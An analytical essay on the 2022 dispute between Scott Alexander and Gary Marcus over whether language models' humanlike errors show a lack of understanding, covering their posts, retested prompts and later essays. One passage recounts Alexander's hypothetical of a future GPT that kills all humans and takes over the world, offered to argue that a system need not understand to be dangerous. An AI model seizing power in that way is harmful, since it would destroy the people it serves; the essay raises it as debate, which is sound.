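# Do humanlike errors count against machine understanding? The dispute between Scott Alexander and Gary Marcus

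## The 2022 exchange and the terms it turns on

In June 2022 Scott Alexander and Gary Marcus argued in public about what it means when a computer program that writes fluent English gets an easy question wrong. Alexander, a psychiatrist who had become known for his blog Slate Star Codex and by then wrote its successor, Astral Codex Ten, thought that the programs' mistakes looked much like those of people who plainly do understand the world, and that larger programs would make fewer of them. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, thought that the mistakes were a sign that the programs lacked something that making them larger would not supply. He had founded two AI companies, had written *Rebooting AI* (2019) with the NYU computer scientist Ernest Davis, and had long favoured a different way of building such systems.

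The programs were language models. A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple arithmetic units, trained to predict the next piece of text. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network, its parameters, to improve its predictions across a huge collection of writing. The makers don't program in rules of grammar or everyday facts, such as that a dropped cup falls. To use the model, a person types an opening, called the prompt, and the program adds a likely next word, then another, until it has produced a passage.

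The exchange concerned two OpenAI models that differed mainly in scale. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and 40 gigabytes of training text from 8 million websites, according to *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, Marcus's January 2020 critique in The Gradient. Its successor, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters and 450 gigabytes of training text, according to Marcus and Davis's *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020). Training compute rose from tens of petaflop/s-days to several thousand, MIT Technology Review (2021) reported; one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day. Because the design barely changed, Alexander and Marcus both treated the two models as a test of what size alone can do.

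### Four posts in about a week

The quarrel began with pictures. Alexander had written about DALL-E 2, an OpenAI program that draws images from descriptions, and had predicted that its sillier errors would disappear within months. A reader called Vitor objected that the errors came from the lack of an "internal world model", and offered to bet on it. Alexander accepted and gave his reasons in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* (in full, "My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs"), which Scene Wiki's *Gary Marcus*, an index of people who appear on the blog, dates to 7 June 2022. He described a cycle. A company shows off a new model; a critic, "usually Gary Marcus", finds trivial tasks that defeat it and concludes that those tasks need real intelligence; a bigger model then does them, and the critic finds slightly harder ones. To illustrate, Alexander typed Marcus's old prompts into a newer GPT-3 and found most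 of the failures gone. He did not claim to have refuted Marcus. Some hidden ingredient might still be missing, he wrote, but the published failures could not be evidence of it, since each of them got corrected in a year or two. ("Each" is too strong: by his own scoring a couple of them survived.)

Marcus replied immediately in *What does it mean when an AI fails*. He wrote that Alexander's post had appeared "yesterday", which would put the reply on 8 June, but a test report that he and Davis dated 7 June already mentions the reply, so one of these dates is a day off. He granted that the newer models were more likely to get any given example right, but he saw "zero qualitative change" because they still had no cognitive models of the world and still broke easily. He offered his own bet that, given unrestricted access to GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, he and Davis would find plenty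 of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day.

Alexander declined because he expected them to find plenty as well. His second post, *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* on Astral Codex Ten, was out by 11 June, when the SSC Podcast (2022) carried a reading of it. In the post, he defended a version of the scaling hypothesis, which holds that models of the same basic design gain new abilities, perhaps up to human level, as their size and training data grow. GPT-2, with about 1 billion parameters, reasoned badly, and GPT-3, with about 100 billion, reasoned noticeably better. His admittedly "irresponsible" guess for the human brain was 100 trillion. He did not see how anyone could conclude from this trend that it must stop short of human ability. He added that people reason less reliably than the argument assumes, and that a five-year-old had done only a little better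 than GPT-3 on Marcus's questions. He was "close to 50-50" on whether scaling would reach human level.

Marcus replied within days in the fourth post, *Does AI really need a paradigm shift*, which calls the third post Alexander's second critique "of the week". He complained that he had never claimed proof, only that the failures of very large and expensive models were evidence that researchers should look at alternatives. In a footnote he also rejected the human comparison, remarking that nobody builds an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with the breadth of human thought) by building one that gets sums wrong. He put the chance that AGI will need a paradigm shift, meaning a change in basic design, at 90%, and the chance that it will need symbol manipulation, in which a program stores and combines explicit statements by rule, at 80%.

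Alexander closed the exchange in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 228*. He changed "proves" to "evidence" in his text, compared his odds with Marcus's and said he would stop. He gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving without another paradigm shift, compared with Marcus's 10%, and a 66% chance of arriving without symbol manipulation, compared with Marcus's 20%. They disagreed less than the titles suggest, and neither thought the matter was settled.

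### Three prompts

Both men based their arguments on how the models continued short stories and questions. Three of these follow. Both models are long out of date, and their answers are included as examples of the evidence each side used.

| Prompt, in brief | Earlier answer | Answer in Alexander's 2022 retest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two trophies are on a table and someone adds another. How many? | GPT-2: "five trophies and I'm like, 'Well, I can live with that, right?'" | "three" |
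| The speaker left clothes at the dry cleaner's yesterday and has not collected them. Where are they? | GPT-3, 2020: "I have a lot of clothes." | "Your clothes are at the dry cleaner's." |
| A defence lawyer due in court has stained suit trousers and a clean, expensive French bathing suit. | GPT-3, 2020: the lawyer wears the bathing suit, and a bailiff leads the way to the courtroom. | The lawyer wears it, though this would not normally be proper attire, and might plead lack of time to change. |

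None of the three examples requires special knowledge. The one about trophies requires keeping count of objects as a scene changes, the one about clothes requires remembering where something is when nobody has moved it, and the one about the bathing suit requires knowing how a judge would react. A person answers by picturing the situation, but the 2020 answers read as if the model had not done so.

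Alexander and Marcus also graded the bathing suit answer differently. Alexander gave the 2022 answer half-credit because the prompt already leaned towards the bathing suit and the continuation flagged it as a bad idea. Marcus listed the same answer among the examples that had "stood the test of time", meaning that the model still failed. In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) ran the prompt themselves, got nearly the same opening sentence, and marked the whole answer a failure. They acknowledged that their version contained an absurdity that Alexander's did not, the suggestion that a court might relax its dress code in hot weather.

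Alexander counted five to seven successes on nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, and four and a half on six that the first GPT-3 had failed. Davis and Marcus pointed out that retesting only the failures can reveal improvement but never deterioration. They reran all 80 of their examples and counted 50% successes, up from 45% in 2020. Some earlier successes had become failures. When told that six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join, the 2020 model had answered seven, but the 2022 model answered five.

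The full record of the 2020 tests shows a further weakness in the retest. Marcus and Davis (2020), in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, list most prompts twice, once with the model always returning the continuation it rates most likely and once with some randomness added. Alexander saw clear improvement on four prompts. On two of them (getting a wide table through a doorway, and stirring lemonade with a cigarette), the 2020 model had already given an acceptable answer at one setting and a bad one at the other. Part of the progress Alexander saw was therefore variation that the old model already showed. The magazine article had printed only the bad answers to these two prompts, so part of Marcus and Davis's evidence of incapacity was also just one of the model's two answers.

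Their own totals deserve no more weight. They had designed the prompts to be hard and had thrown out those that a GPT-3-powered game handled well, and they called the 2020 totals "essentially meaningless". The rise from 45% to 50% has the same problem, and the 2022 run used one setting where the earlier run had used two. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of size, the factor in Alexander's title, because Marcus identified the 2022 version as InstructGPT, a GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on top of text prediction. The results support the fairly modest conclusion that the newer model drifted into nonsense less often, as Davis and Marcus agreed, but still got many easy questions wrong.

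### Understanding, world models and pattern matching

Part of the dispute arises because Marcus and Alexander use "understanding" differently. Marcus explained his use of the word in The Gradient, where he disputed a remark by OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever that a machine able to predict the next word perfectly would have the equivalent of understanding. Marcus argues that prediction is only one component of comprehension. Understanding a sentence means interpreting it, by working out what has happened and keeping track of the objects and events in it. A reader of the trophy prompt could predict that a number comes next without understanding that three trophies are now on the table. Marcus adds that people often comprehend well what they failed to predict, since anything interesting they hear is partly a surprise.

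Alexander doesn't formally define understanding, but his second post implies a definition. On his account, minds begin with shallow pattern matching and build deeper patterns with more brainpower and training. Modelling the world is among the deepest of these patterns. Understanding therefore comes in degrees and doesn't require a separate faculty. A child who has learned to chant that seven eights are fifty-six understands a little about multiplication, and she understands more when she can use the fact to split sweets among friends.

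A world model is an internal representation of things, places and causes that a system can use to work out what would happen. Someone who hears that a friend left an umbrella on the number 12 bus can infer, without being told, that the umbrella is now moving around town and will probably end the night at the depot. Alexander accepts that people make such inferences, but says they have world models only in the sense that they have utility functions, the formulas economists use to rank a person's preferences. In both cases, he argues, messy habits of thought come close to the formal model when they work well.

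Marcus uses "pattern matching" to mean producing an answer because it resembles past examples, without working it out from how things are. People often do this. When a waiter says "enjoy your meal", a customer may reply "you too" because that usually follows a kind wish. Marcus and Davis explain one of GPT-3's stranger answers in a similar way. In it, a person dies after drinking cranberry juice with a spoonful of grape juice added. The prompt mentions a drink that looks all right and a nose too blocked to smell it, and such passages in GPT-3's training text tend to end in poisoning. Alexander would dispute Marcus's contrast between pattern matching and working things out, because he thinks the second is itself made of several layers of the first.

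The remaining two terms, competence and performance, come from linguistics. Competence is what a mind is able to do, and performance is what it does on a given occasion, under limits of memory, attention or instruction. A shopkeeper who can add a column of figures may drop a digit when the phone rings. We still say she can do arithmetic, because we can identify what interfered and she gets the sum right once the phone stops.

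Both sides had examples that invite the same argument for machines. Alexander gave GPT-3 a story about someone who left their keys in a pub and went home, and the model placed the keys in a purse. When he recast the story as an explicit question, the model placed them on the table in the bar. Marcus and Davis found that GPT-3 passed the grape juice test if they first explained that some mixtures are dangerous and others safe, and then offered the two verdicts as a multiple choice. They wrote that an optimist will say the knowledge was there all along and the wording hid it, and they replied that nobody can tell in advance which wording will bring out the right answer. Guessing would also pass a two-option question half the time. The shopkeeper's obstacle has an independent explanation, but in 2022 neither side had one for GPT-3.

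### Where the two part

Much of the exchange concerns forecasts, which can be checked in time. The questions about error are harder to settle, and they depend on one another. One is what people's errors show about human understanding. If a drowsy adult accepts an absurd story, Alexander infers that world-modelling is patchy and effortful in everyone. Under the distinction between competence and performance, however, the adult may have the full ability but not be using it at the time. If that is right, the comparison with machines gives Alexander's argument less support.

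It also assumes that the mistakes are of the same kind. Two pupils can each miss four questions in ten, one through haste and the other because he misunderstands fractions, and a teacher would treat them differently. The pupils have the same score but different error profiles, meaning they differ in which items they get wrong and how. Comparing a model's score with a child's doesn't show whether their error profiles are alike.

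The bathing suit error does not establish that the model lacks a world model, because a badly worded prompt, an unlucky sample, or an incomplete world model could also explain it. Marcus partly conceded this when he wrote that, with so little access to the models, no particular illustration could be perfectly solid, and that his case rested on whether the general kinds of failure kept recurring. Likewise, a corrected answer need not mean that the model now represents the scene. Marcus suggested that the company might have added such examples to its secret training data, although Alexander had tried a similar new question alongside each old one to guard against this.

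Alexander and Marcus also judged models by different standards. Alexander suggested a human one and gave a 66% chance that, before 2030, a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors of practical reasoning, and might for instance beat a ten-year-old. Marcus cared more about reliability, meaning how seldom a system fails across the cases it will meet. By that measure, an error still counts even if a tired person would have made it too. The psychologist Steven Pinker, with whom Marcus did his dissertation work, separates the scientific question of how minds work from the engineering question of whether scaling will produce AGI in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters and trained on more examples*. He sees no sense in setting a single permanent benchmark for the scientific question. He regards Marcus and Davis's changing tests as ordinary scientific practice, whereas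 the cycle Alexander describes makes them look like evasion.

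## Alexander's argument from human mistakes

Before he could answer Marcus, Alexander had to say what he took Marcus's reasoning to be. He did so in his second 2022 post on Astral Codex Ten, roughly as follows. GPT makes ridiculous mistakes that no human would make. Anyone able to model the world would never make them. GPT therefore lacks a particular skill, world-modelling, and will stay deficient until somebody works out how to add it. Alexander's reply is to look at people:

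1. Marcus infers from a language model's absurd errors that it has no world model.
2. People make absurd errors of the same sort.
3. People have world models, if anything does.
4. A system can therefore make absurd errors and still have a world model, so Marcus's inference fails.

Alexander's conclusion follows from his premises, because one creature that has a world model and still makes silly mistakes is enough to disprove a rule that the two never go together. The doubtful premise is that people's errors are of the same sort as the models'. His evidence is varied. He cites the five-year-old who did only slightly better than GPT-3, the Uzbek peasants whom the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria questioned about bears and camels, and the inattentive adults in Sarah Constantin's essay *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*. He also cites a well-known psychology question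 about Linda, a woman described in a way that makes her sound like a feminist. Many people judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Finally, he quotes an anonymous message-board post about people with low IQ scores, but it deserves no weight because he admits that he cannot verify who wrote it.

Alexander also described a mistake of his own. One of Marcus's prompts concerns two friends who want to buy someone called Jack a top, and Alexander called it "the top prompt" in his first 2022 post on Astral Codex Ten. Each time he reread the post while editing, he took the phrase to mean the first prompt in the article. He left the sentence in as a reminder not to feel superior. His mistake resembles a language model's, since the more common sense of a word led him to misread it, but he also noticed it and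 could say what had gone wrong.

After describing the five-year-old, Alexander asks whether she had world-modelling ability. Either answer is a problem for Marcus. If she had it, then failures like GPT-3's are compatible with having it. If she lacked it, then children acquire it by growing and learning, since a five-year-old isn't missing a lobe of the brain and is running "the same processes, only worse" than an adult. A neural network might then acquire it in a similar way. Marcus could reply that the child has the ability but uses it only some of the time. Alexander anticipated this, guessing that Marcus attributes world-modelling to a special brain region, perhaps the prefrontal cortex, which is "only online part of the time". Examples of human error can't rule out that view, because a part-time ability would produce the same errors. To answer it, Alexander needs a theory of where the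 ability comes from.

### How much he claims

The numbered argument supports the conclusion that errors don't refute understanding, but not the stronger claim that language models understand as people do, only less well. A stopped clock and a clock painted on a wall can both show the wrong time, but this shared error is no reason to think the painted clock has a mechanism.

In 2022 Alexander asserted only the modest conclusion, as a concession in his first post shows. ELIZA, a chatbot of the 1960s, answered typed remarks by simple rules and kept no track of the conversation, so anyone who typed "Hello" after an hour of talk got a "Hello" back. Alexander imagines a critic who complains about this, and an ELIZA 2.0, released a year later, that asks the user why they are saying hello now. He even supposes that the improvement arose without anyone writing a rule for it. The critic, he says, could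 still justifiably call the new program slightly less dumb and nothing like a real human intelligence.

The concession limits what his own retests of GPT-3 can prove. If a corrected ELIZA needn't understand anything, a GPT-3 that now counts the trophies correctly needn't either.

Alexander is also careful in what he claims about future models. He asks the reader to imagine an ideal test containing every reasoning problem one might put to a person. Suppose GPT-2 gets 20% of it right and GPT-3 gets 40%. Alexander doesn't see how Marcus can rule out a later GPT getting 100%, because Marcus cannot name a kind of reasoning problem that no GPT will ever solve. The example shows only that a perfect score is possible, since a score that has doubled once may still level off at 70%. Alexander also suspects that Marcus would dismiss even a perfect score as the result of something like a giant lookup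 table, a list that pairs each question with its answer. If Marcus did hold that view, the errors would hardly matter to his case, since he would give the same verdict without them.

### World models as approximations

Alexander starts his own account by comparing world models to utility functions, which give each outcome a number. Real choices don't always fit a utility function. Someone may prefer tea to coffee and coffee to cocoa, then choose cocoa over tea, and no set of numbers fits all three choices. Economists still get good predictions from utility functions because people mostly behave as if they followed them. Alexander thinks that "she has a model of the world" is true in the same loose way. On his account, people make mistakes like wearing a bathing suit to court when the messy habits of thought behind that model perform badly.

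Alexander attributes the habits to pattern matching driven by prediction. In his account, the brain adds deeper layers to predict better, and some of them eventually look like formal logic. People who reason well grew up in a culture with a strong tradition of abstract thought, and are old enough, awake enough and attentive enough to use it.

In The Gradient, Marcus placed himself among the nativists, with Plato, Kant and the linguist Noam Chomsky. Nativists hold that intelligence in people and animals grows from firm starting points, such as a universal grammar or built-in mechanisms for representing physical objects. The rival view, associated with John Locke, is that intelligence comes almost entirely from learning through experience. Alexander is closer to Locke, but he grants that evolution has hard-coded a good deal into the brain. He thinks this hard-coding is helpful but not strictly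 necessary.

Almost any single answer from a child or a machine fits Alexander's account, because it predicts success when the habits work and failure when they don't. He doesn't discuss this weakness. The account does predict that errors become rarer with more brainpower, more training and closer attention. But the view he attributes to Marcus, that people have a special faculty that is only partly online, predicts much the same trend in people. Alexander uses other evidence to choose between the two views.

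### Plasticity, chimpanzees and long multiplication

The brain is plastic, so when one part dies another can usually take over its work. Alexander concludes that much of the difference between brain regions comes from training, and depends on which sense organs and muscles a region is near. He also notes that people share a fairly consistent brain area for reading, although literacy is too recent for evolution to have built one. If undifferentiated tissue can learn to read, he suggests, an undifferentiated artificial network might progress from simple patterns, such as edges in an image, to complicated ones and eventually to modelling the world.

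This is decent evidence that brain tissue is adaptable, but weaker evidence about language models. All the tissue belongs to one kind of organ, with whatever learning rules evolution gave it, and the brain learns from sight, touch and action as well as words. The takeover is also often incomplete, since many adults who lose their speech to a stroke never fully recover it.

Alexander argues that the roughly five million years since humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor were long enough to enlarge the brain but too short to evolve a fundamentally new kind. Yet in that time humans quickly gained abilities that had not appeared in hundreds of millions of years. He sees a parallel in GPT-3, which could do things that GPT-2 could not and that nobody had built in, such as unscrambling words, using a newly coined word in a sentence and adding three-digit numbers.

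Alexander allows that the architecture may have changed a little between chimpanzee and human brains. The larger difficulty is that a chimpanzee can already find food, climb and keep track of its rivals, so its brain must already represent objects and places somehow. Enlarging that brain might well produce a better world model, and a nativist could accept this whole account of chimpanzees. Marcus and Alexander disagree about whether enlarging a text predictor produces a world model in the first place.

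Alexander's third argument draws on his own experience. His brain is in some sense a supercomputer that outperforms the best calculating machines, yet he has trouble multiplying three-digit numbers in his head. He infers that the brain mainly does something other than arithmetic, and that he uses that ability, very inefficiently, to imitate arithmetic. GPT also ran on a supercomputer, and as it grew it was slowly learning to multiply two-digit and then three-digit numbers. Alexander felt "a sort of kinship" with it and described it, like himself, as "a trash heap of patterns" that can sometimes reason logically. The two do share this weakness, but different systems can share a weakness for different reasons. People struggle with mental arithmetic largely because they lose track of intermediate results, and most can multiply three-digit numbers on paper.

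In 2022 Alexander also put the odds of this stronger claim at "close to 50-50". He was not at all sure it was true, and allowed that perhaps the prefrontal cortex "actually is magic", but he thought Marcus had treated the claim as almost ruled out.

### Dreams

Alexander had first made the comparison with impaired human thought three years earlier, in 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2. In Slate Star Codex's *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?*, he discussed a battle scene that GPT-2 had written from a prompt about Legolas and Gimli, characters in *The Lord of the Rings*. The scene includes the right companions and a victory over the orcs. But Gimli charges among the first and is later described as having taken no part in the fight, and the number of Rings shifts between one and two. Alexander thought the scene read like a dream, and he claimed that GPT-2 writes dreams because "it works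 the same way as the dreaming brain".

Alexander's explanation was that the brain constantly predicts what the senses will report next, and builds a detailed model of the world by doing so. In waking life the senses correct the predictions. In sleep the predictions continue unchecked, perhaps from some scrap of the day's events, as GPT-2 continues from its prompt. He considered three reasons why this might produce dream logic, in which Aragorn might also be one's maths teacher. The neuroscientists Hobson, Hong and Friston propose that a sleeping brain is simplifying its model of the world, but Alexander said he didn't understand how running nonsense through a model would simplify it. Machine learning researchers told him about networks that must generate random material as part of their training, which he didn't fully understand either. His last suggestion was that "maybe this is just what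 bad prediction machines sound like". Keeping characters and settings consistent may be the hardest part of prediction and the first to fail on a weak machine, and a sleeping brain might be running at 5% of capacity, though that figure is a guess.

A day later he answered a machine learning researcher who still thought GPT-2 was a brute-force pattern matcher that blended the internet into slurry. Alexander replied that people do the same thing but blend more finely. A careless plagiarist copies a sentence, a better one changes some words, and a very good one changes everything except the underlying idea, and then nobody calls it plagiarism. He was already making the stronger claim in 2019, with more confidence than he showed three years later.

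Alexander returns to dreams in the 2022 post, this time treating the dreamer as a test subject. He mentions that Konkoly and colleagues had managed to ask people questions while they were dreaming, and he predicts that dreamers would do only moderately well on Marcus's prompts. He never ran the experiment. Instead, he describes a dream he had shortly before his own wedding, in which the bride didn't appear and he married a friend so as not to disappoint the guests. This made total sense to him while he slept. He rates it at least as bad a failure as the lawyer in the bathing suit.

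The dream is a fair match for the lawyer story, because each keeps one social rule (dress for court, give the guests a wedding) and drops the reason for it. But the dream is weak evidence for the argument. Everyone grants that Alexander still had a world model while dreaming, because he had one before he fell asleep and after he woke, so his dream is a clear case of an ability that is present but switched off. A language model has no waking life that could provide the same evidence, so the dream leaves open whether GPT-3 has an ability it fails to use or lacks the ability.

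Alexander is a psychiatrist, but in these posts he doesn't compare language models' errors to those of people with brain damage. In 2019 he mentions the voices that people with schizophrenia hear, as an example of a predicting system that also generates. In 2022 he mentions giving cognitive exams to patients from "low-functioning populations", without mentioning injury. He brings up brain damage only when discussing plasticity, as something the brain recovers from. The blog post *LLMs confabulate not hallucinate* (2023) does make the comparison. It proposes the psychiatric term "confabulation" for a model's invented facts, by analogy with amnesiac patients who make up a plausible account of an event they cannot remember. That analogy would have suited Alexander's argument poorly, because an amnesiac has lost a component, which is close to what Marcus says about language models. The children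 and dreamers in Alexander's examples have all their components but use them badly.

### Iblis examines the humans

*What Is Man, That Thou Art Mindful Of Him?*, published on Astral Codex Ten in September 2025, turns the comparison into a comedy. God and Iblis, the devil of Islamic tradition, are guests of Dwarkesh Patel, a real podcaster who interviews AI researchers. God is proud of humans, his new "biological intelligences". Iblis thinks they are a fraud and presents transcripts as evidence.

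In Alexander's dialogue, Iblis gives examples of human mistakes. One man can solve the problems he met at school but not an unfamiliar problem that needs the same mathematics. Another person is fooled by a question about two things that each weigh a pound, which Iblis blames on pattern matching to the word "bricks" without any world model. A woman with a PhD draws a poor map of Europe from memory. Humans also fail to consider that a surgeon might be somebody's mother. Iblis says their morals collapse outside the situations they were trained on, and that they obey harmful requests far more often when an authority figure makes them. He concludes that humans are "obligate bullshitters" and that scaling up the chimpanzee brain has failed.

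The satire is a reductio ad absurdum of the sceptic's rule that whatever fails such tests doesn't understand. Humans fail them too, so the rule implies that humans don't understand. Since humans do understand, the rule is false. But the argument doesn't refute the weaker claim that errors are evidence against understanding, which Marcus had made in 2022.

An error is stronger evidence against understanding the more often it occurs without understanding than with it. Suppose 30% of people who understand a subject get a trick question wrong, as do 40% of those who don't. A wrong answer then multiplies the odds against understanding by 40/30, or about 1.3, and a right answer multiplies the odds in favour by 70/60, or about 1.2, so the question tells us little either way. If instead 1% of those who understand and 50% of those who don't get a question wrong, a wrong answer multiplies the odds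 against understanding by 50. Iblis's bricks belong with the trick questions, since so many people get them wrong. Adding one trophy to two looks much more like the second kind of question, at least for an adult who is awake. The satire therefore discredits tests that people commonly fail, whether they are used as evidence for or against understanding, but it doesn't discredit tests that people rarely fail.

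Alexander's argument is more effective against how critics collect errors. God complains that Iblis keeps "testing, poking, prodding, until something snaps". A tester with unlimited attempts will find a failure whether or not the subject understands, so merely finding one is no evidence either way. This objection applies to the bet on GPT-4 that Marcus proposed in 2022 and Alexander declined, and equally to an admirer who collects successes, as God does when he opens with the mathematician Terence Tao. Iblis also gathers his failures from many different humans, and no single person need have made all of them.

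The reductio works because everybody already believes, on other grounds, that people understand things, but there is no such agreement about language models. Refuting a bad argument against machine understanding doesn't show that machines understand, and God doesn't really offer an argument that they do. He says that something about humans "reminds Me of Myself" even when they make mistakes, and that he thinks of them as his children. Some of his defences are AI companies' excuses (that was an obsolete version, the next one will have a bigger brain), and he admits that he needs critics like Iblis to keep him honest. Readers laugh at Iblis in the joke about chimpanzees because they know how that experiment turned out, but they don't have the same knowledge about language models.

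### From errors to training

In his non-satirical essays, Alexander had meanwhile moved towards the stronger claim. Alexander (2025), in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, dated 8 July, reported that ChatGPT 4o had finally met the terms of his picture bet, which required a program to draw at least three of five elaborate scenes correctly. He had claimed victory in September 2022 based on pictures from Google's Imagen, but an independent evaluator found them insufficient. He took the eventual success as evidence against the idea that such programs are "stochastic parrots", which string likely words together without grasping them, and argued that sufficiently deep pattern matching is a form of understanding. His ELIZA example still applies, because a critic can accept that a program has improved when it draws what it used to get wrong, and still ask what the improvement consists of.

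A different kind of argument appears in February 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. A token is a word or a fragment of one, and people often dismiss a language model as a mere predictor of the next token. Alexander thinks that they are confusing levels. He sets people and models side by side:

| Level | People | Language models |
| --- | --- | --- |
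| What designed the learner | Evolution, selecting for survival and reproduction | Companies, aiming at profit |
| How the learner learns | Predicting the next sense impression | Predicting the next token |
| What learning builds | World models and ordinary thinking | Probably the same |
| What happens underneath | Strange patterns of neural activity | Strange geometry in the network's numbers |

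Alexander compares a language model's training to evolution. Evolution shaped people to reproduce, but they don't think about reproduction when they do arithmetic. Likewise, he argues, training shaped the model to predict words, but its inner workings need not look like guesses about words. He cites a study by researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. To do this, the model must track how far along the line it is. It places the positions along spirals in a six-dimensional space and compares quantities by rotating them. Using a separate internal feature for each position would take 100 features for a 100-character line, and a single feature that rises steadily would be too imprecise.

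The study supports his point that a simple training goal can produce elaborate machinery. But it concerns line lengths and doesn't show whether Claude represents where someone left their keys. Alexander relies on the parallel with the brain for that. He writes that, in the abstract, the inside of a model "probably looks like a world-model, the same as yours", though he expects some differences of algorithm that might be important. This is still much closer to the stronger claim than the even odds he gave in 2022, and it doesn't depend on human mistakes.

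Alexander returned to human mistakes the next month in Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, which Scene Wiki's entry *Stochastic parrot* dates to 16 March 2026. He writes that critics treat a model's invented facts as a bizarre failure that no normal mind would show, and replies that "AIs say false things for the same reason you do". At school he filled in C on multiple-choice questions he couldn't answer, because a guess might earn a point. Unlike the dreamers and children in his earlier comparisons, the human in this one is awake and competent, and is responding sensibly to how the exam is marked. The example therefore gives the error a cause unrelated to a missing world model, which the earlier ones never quite did. But it covers a narrower range of errors. Guessing can explain why a model invents a date it doesn't know. It is a poor explanation for losing count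 of trophies that the prompt has just listed.

### If the models don't think as people do

Alexander has always had a fallback argument. In the 2022 post he supposes that language models aren't doing what people do, and asks why that should reassure anyone. He imagines a future GPT that kills all humans and takes over the world. Thousands of years later, alien archaeologists find that its training data included Alexander the Great and Caesar. They conclude that it was only matching their pattern and never had true intelligence, but the humans would be dead whether or not the archaeologists were right.

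Alexander cites past surprises about narrow machines as support. In 1979, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that a program able to beat a grandmaster at chess would also be able to find chess boring and prefer to write poetry. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion, couldn't even play checkers. AI had since made great progress on protein folding, a prediction that had sounded crazy ten years earlier. Alexander concluded that machines can be powerful without thinking like humans more easily than people expect.

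Alexander's fallback succeeds against anyone who argues that a system without understanding must be harmless. It is weaker against Marcus, who uses "pattern matching" partly to predict that a system relying on resemblance to past examples should fail when it meets something unlike them. *Against LLM Reductionism* argues that such labels describe language models badly, but it still treats them as claims about what the models can do now and in future. If the claims were true, they would limit how powerful the models could become, which would answer Alexander's "so what?" His examples don't settle whether the claims are true. Chess, for instance, has fixed rules, and a program can excel at it without meeting the kind of novelty that an ordinary day brings.

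Alexander gave the fallback argument a new form in 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He supposes that Marcus is right and AGI needs a design as new as the transformer, the network design behind language models, was in 2017. He estimates the wait using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that things tend to last as long again as they have already lasted. One way to write the rule is that, after *t* years without a comparable advance, the chance of waiting more than another *x* years is *t*/(*t* + *x*). Nine years after the transformer, the chance of waiting more than nine further years is 1/2, and the chance of waiting more than three is 9/12, which leaves a 25% chance of a breakthrough within three years. For an advance as large as deep learning itself, which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% at about five years.

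These numbers are rough, since each rests on a single interval and on a rule that nobody derived from the history of AI. Alexander regards them as an upper bound on the wait, because the field now has far more researchers and AI systems may soon help them. He adds that companies won't risk a new design while enlarging the old one still works, so if scaling stalls, they will try the alternatives they already have, and progress will resume from where it stopped.

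## Marcus's objection to excusing machines by human mistakes

Marcus answered Alexander's examples of peasants, children and dreamers in a footnote to the last of the four 2022 posts. Across his writing he makes two claims against the comparison with people. The first is that engineers should aim to build a machine that does better than people where people are weak, if it is to deserve the name AGI. The second is that language models' mistakes are evidence that they lack "cognitive models of the world" (his usual name for world models), and that making them larger fixes particular mistakes but not this fault. Alexander aimed his argument from human error at the second claim, but Marcus's footnote defends the first.

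### What a general intelligence is for

In the footnote, Marcus describes two ideas of what an AGI would be. Under the first, which he calls a strawman, an AGI aims to copy people exactly. Under the second, which he holds, it tries to do better than people in some of the ways they are particularly flawed. People are bad at arithmetic, for instance, but showing that a machine is bad at it too should not be enough to call it an AGI. He concludes that Alexander's long passage on Luria's interviews counts only against the strawman. He allows that errors can still show whether a program is a good model of the human mind, a question he worked on with Pinker in his dissertation.

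Marcus gives human error little weight in this dispute, even though he wrote *Kluge*, a book about the flaws of the human mind. In *AI versus the clumsy human mind* (2023), he says that at every public lecture he waits for someone to ask how the author of that book can think people are smarter than machines, and that nobody ever has. His answer is that intelligence has many dimensions. Machines are far ahead of people at some kinds of calculation and far behind in flexibility and in planning for unusual situations. He says people are good at maintaining cognitive models of the world, among other things, but have shaky memory, poor self-control, limited computing power and biases such as anchoring, in which an early number pulls later estimates towards it. He thinks AI should make up for these weaknesses, as calculators and spreadsheets already do.

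The two lists remove the apparent inconsistency. A driver who can't remember where she parked has a bad memory, but she still knows that the car is where she left it. On Marcus's view, most human blunders are like hers, whereas a language model blunders because it has no model of the car park at all. This position is coherent, but the lists only state where each sort of error comes from. They give no reason to believe that GPT-3's errors come from a missing model.

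The argument returned in 2025, when an Apple paper described how reasoning models fail at long puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, and defenders of the models pointed out that people fail at them too. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus agreed that people struggle with complex problems and heavy demands on memory, but he called the defence incomplete because we have every right to expect machines to do things we can't. In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, he had also argued that people who fail often do so for lack of memory, and that a system with gigabytes of memory shouldn't have the same excuse. The memory argument belongs to the diagnosis, since it is meant to rule out an innocent cause, but it is too quick. Those gigabytes mostly store what the model learned in training, and a system with ample storage can still lose its place in a long sequence of moves.

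Alexander never disputes the claim about the goal, and it seems right, but a demand for fewer errors doesn't settle his question of whether a machine understands. A printed tide table is more accurate than any fisherman yet understands nothing about the sea, and a fisherman who misjudges the tide one morning still understands it. Alexander used Luria's peasants as a counterexample to the idea that absurd answers imply a missing world model, not as a specification for AGI, and the footnote doesn't address the counterexample.

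The claim bears on Alexander's forecast that a language model might beat a ten-year-old at practical reasoning before 2030. Marcus could fairly reply that such a machine would still fall well short of what people want from an AGI.

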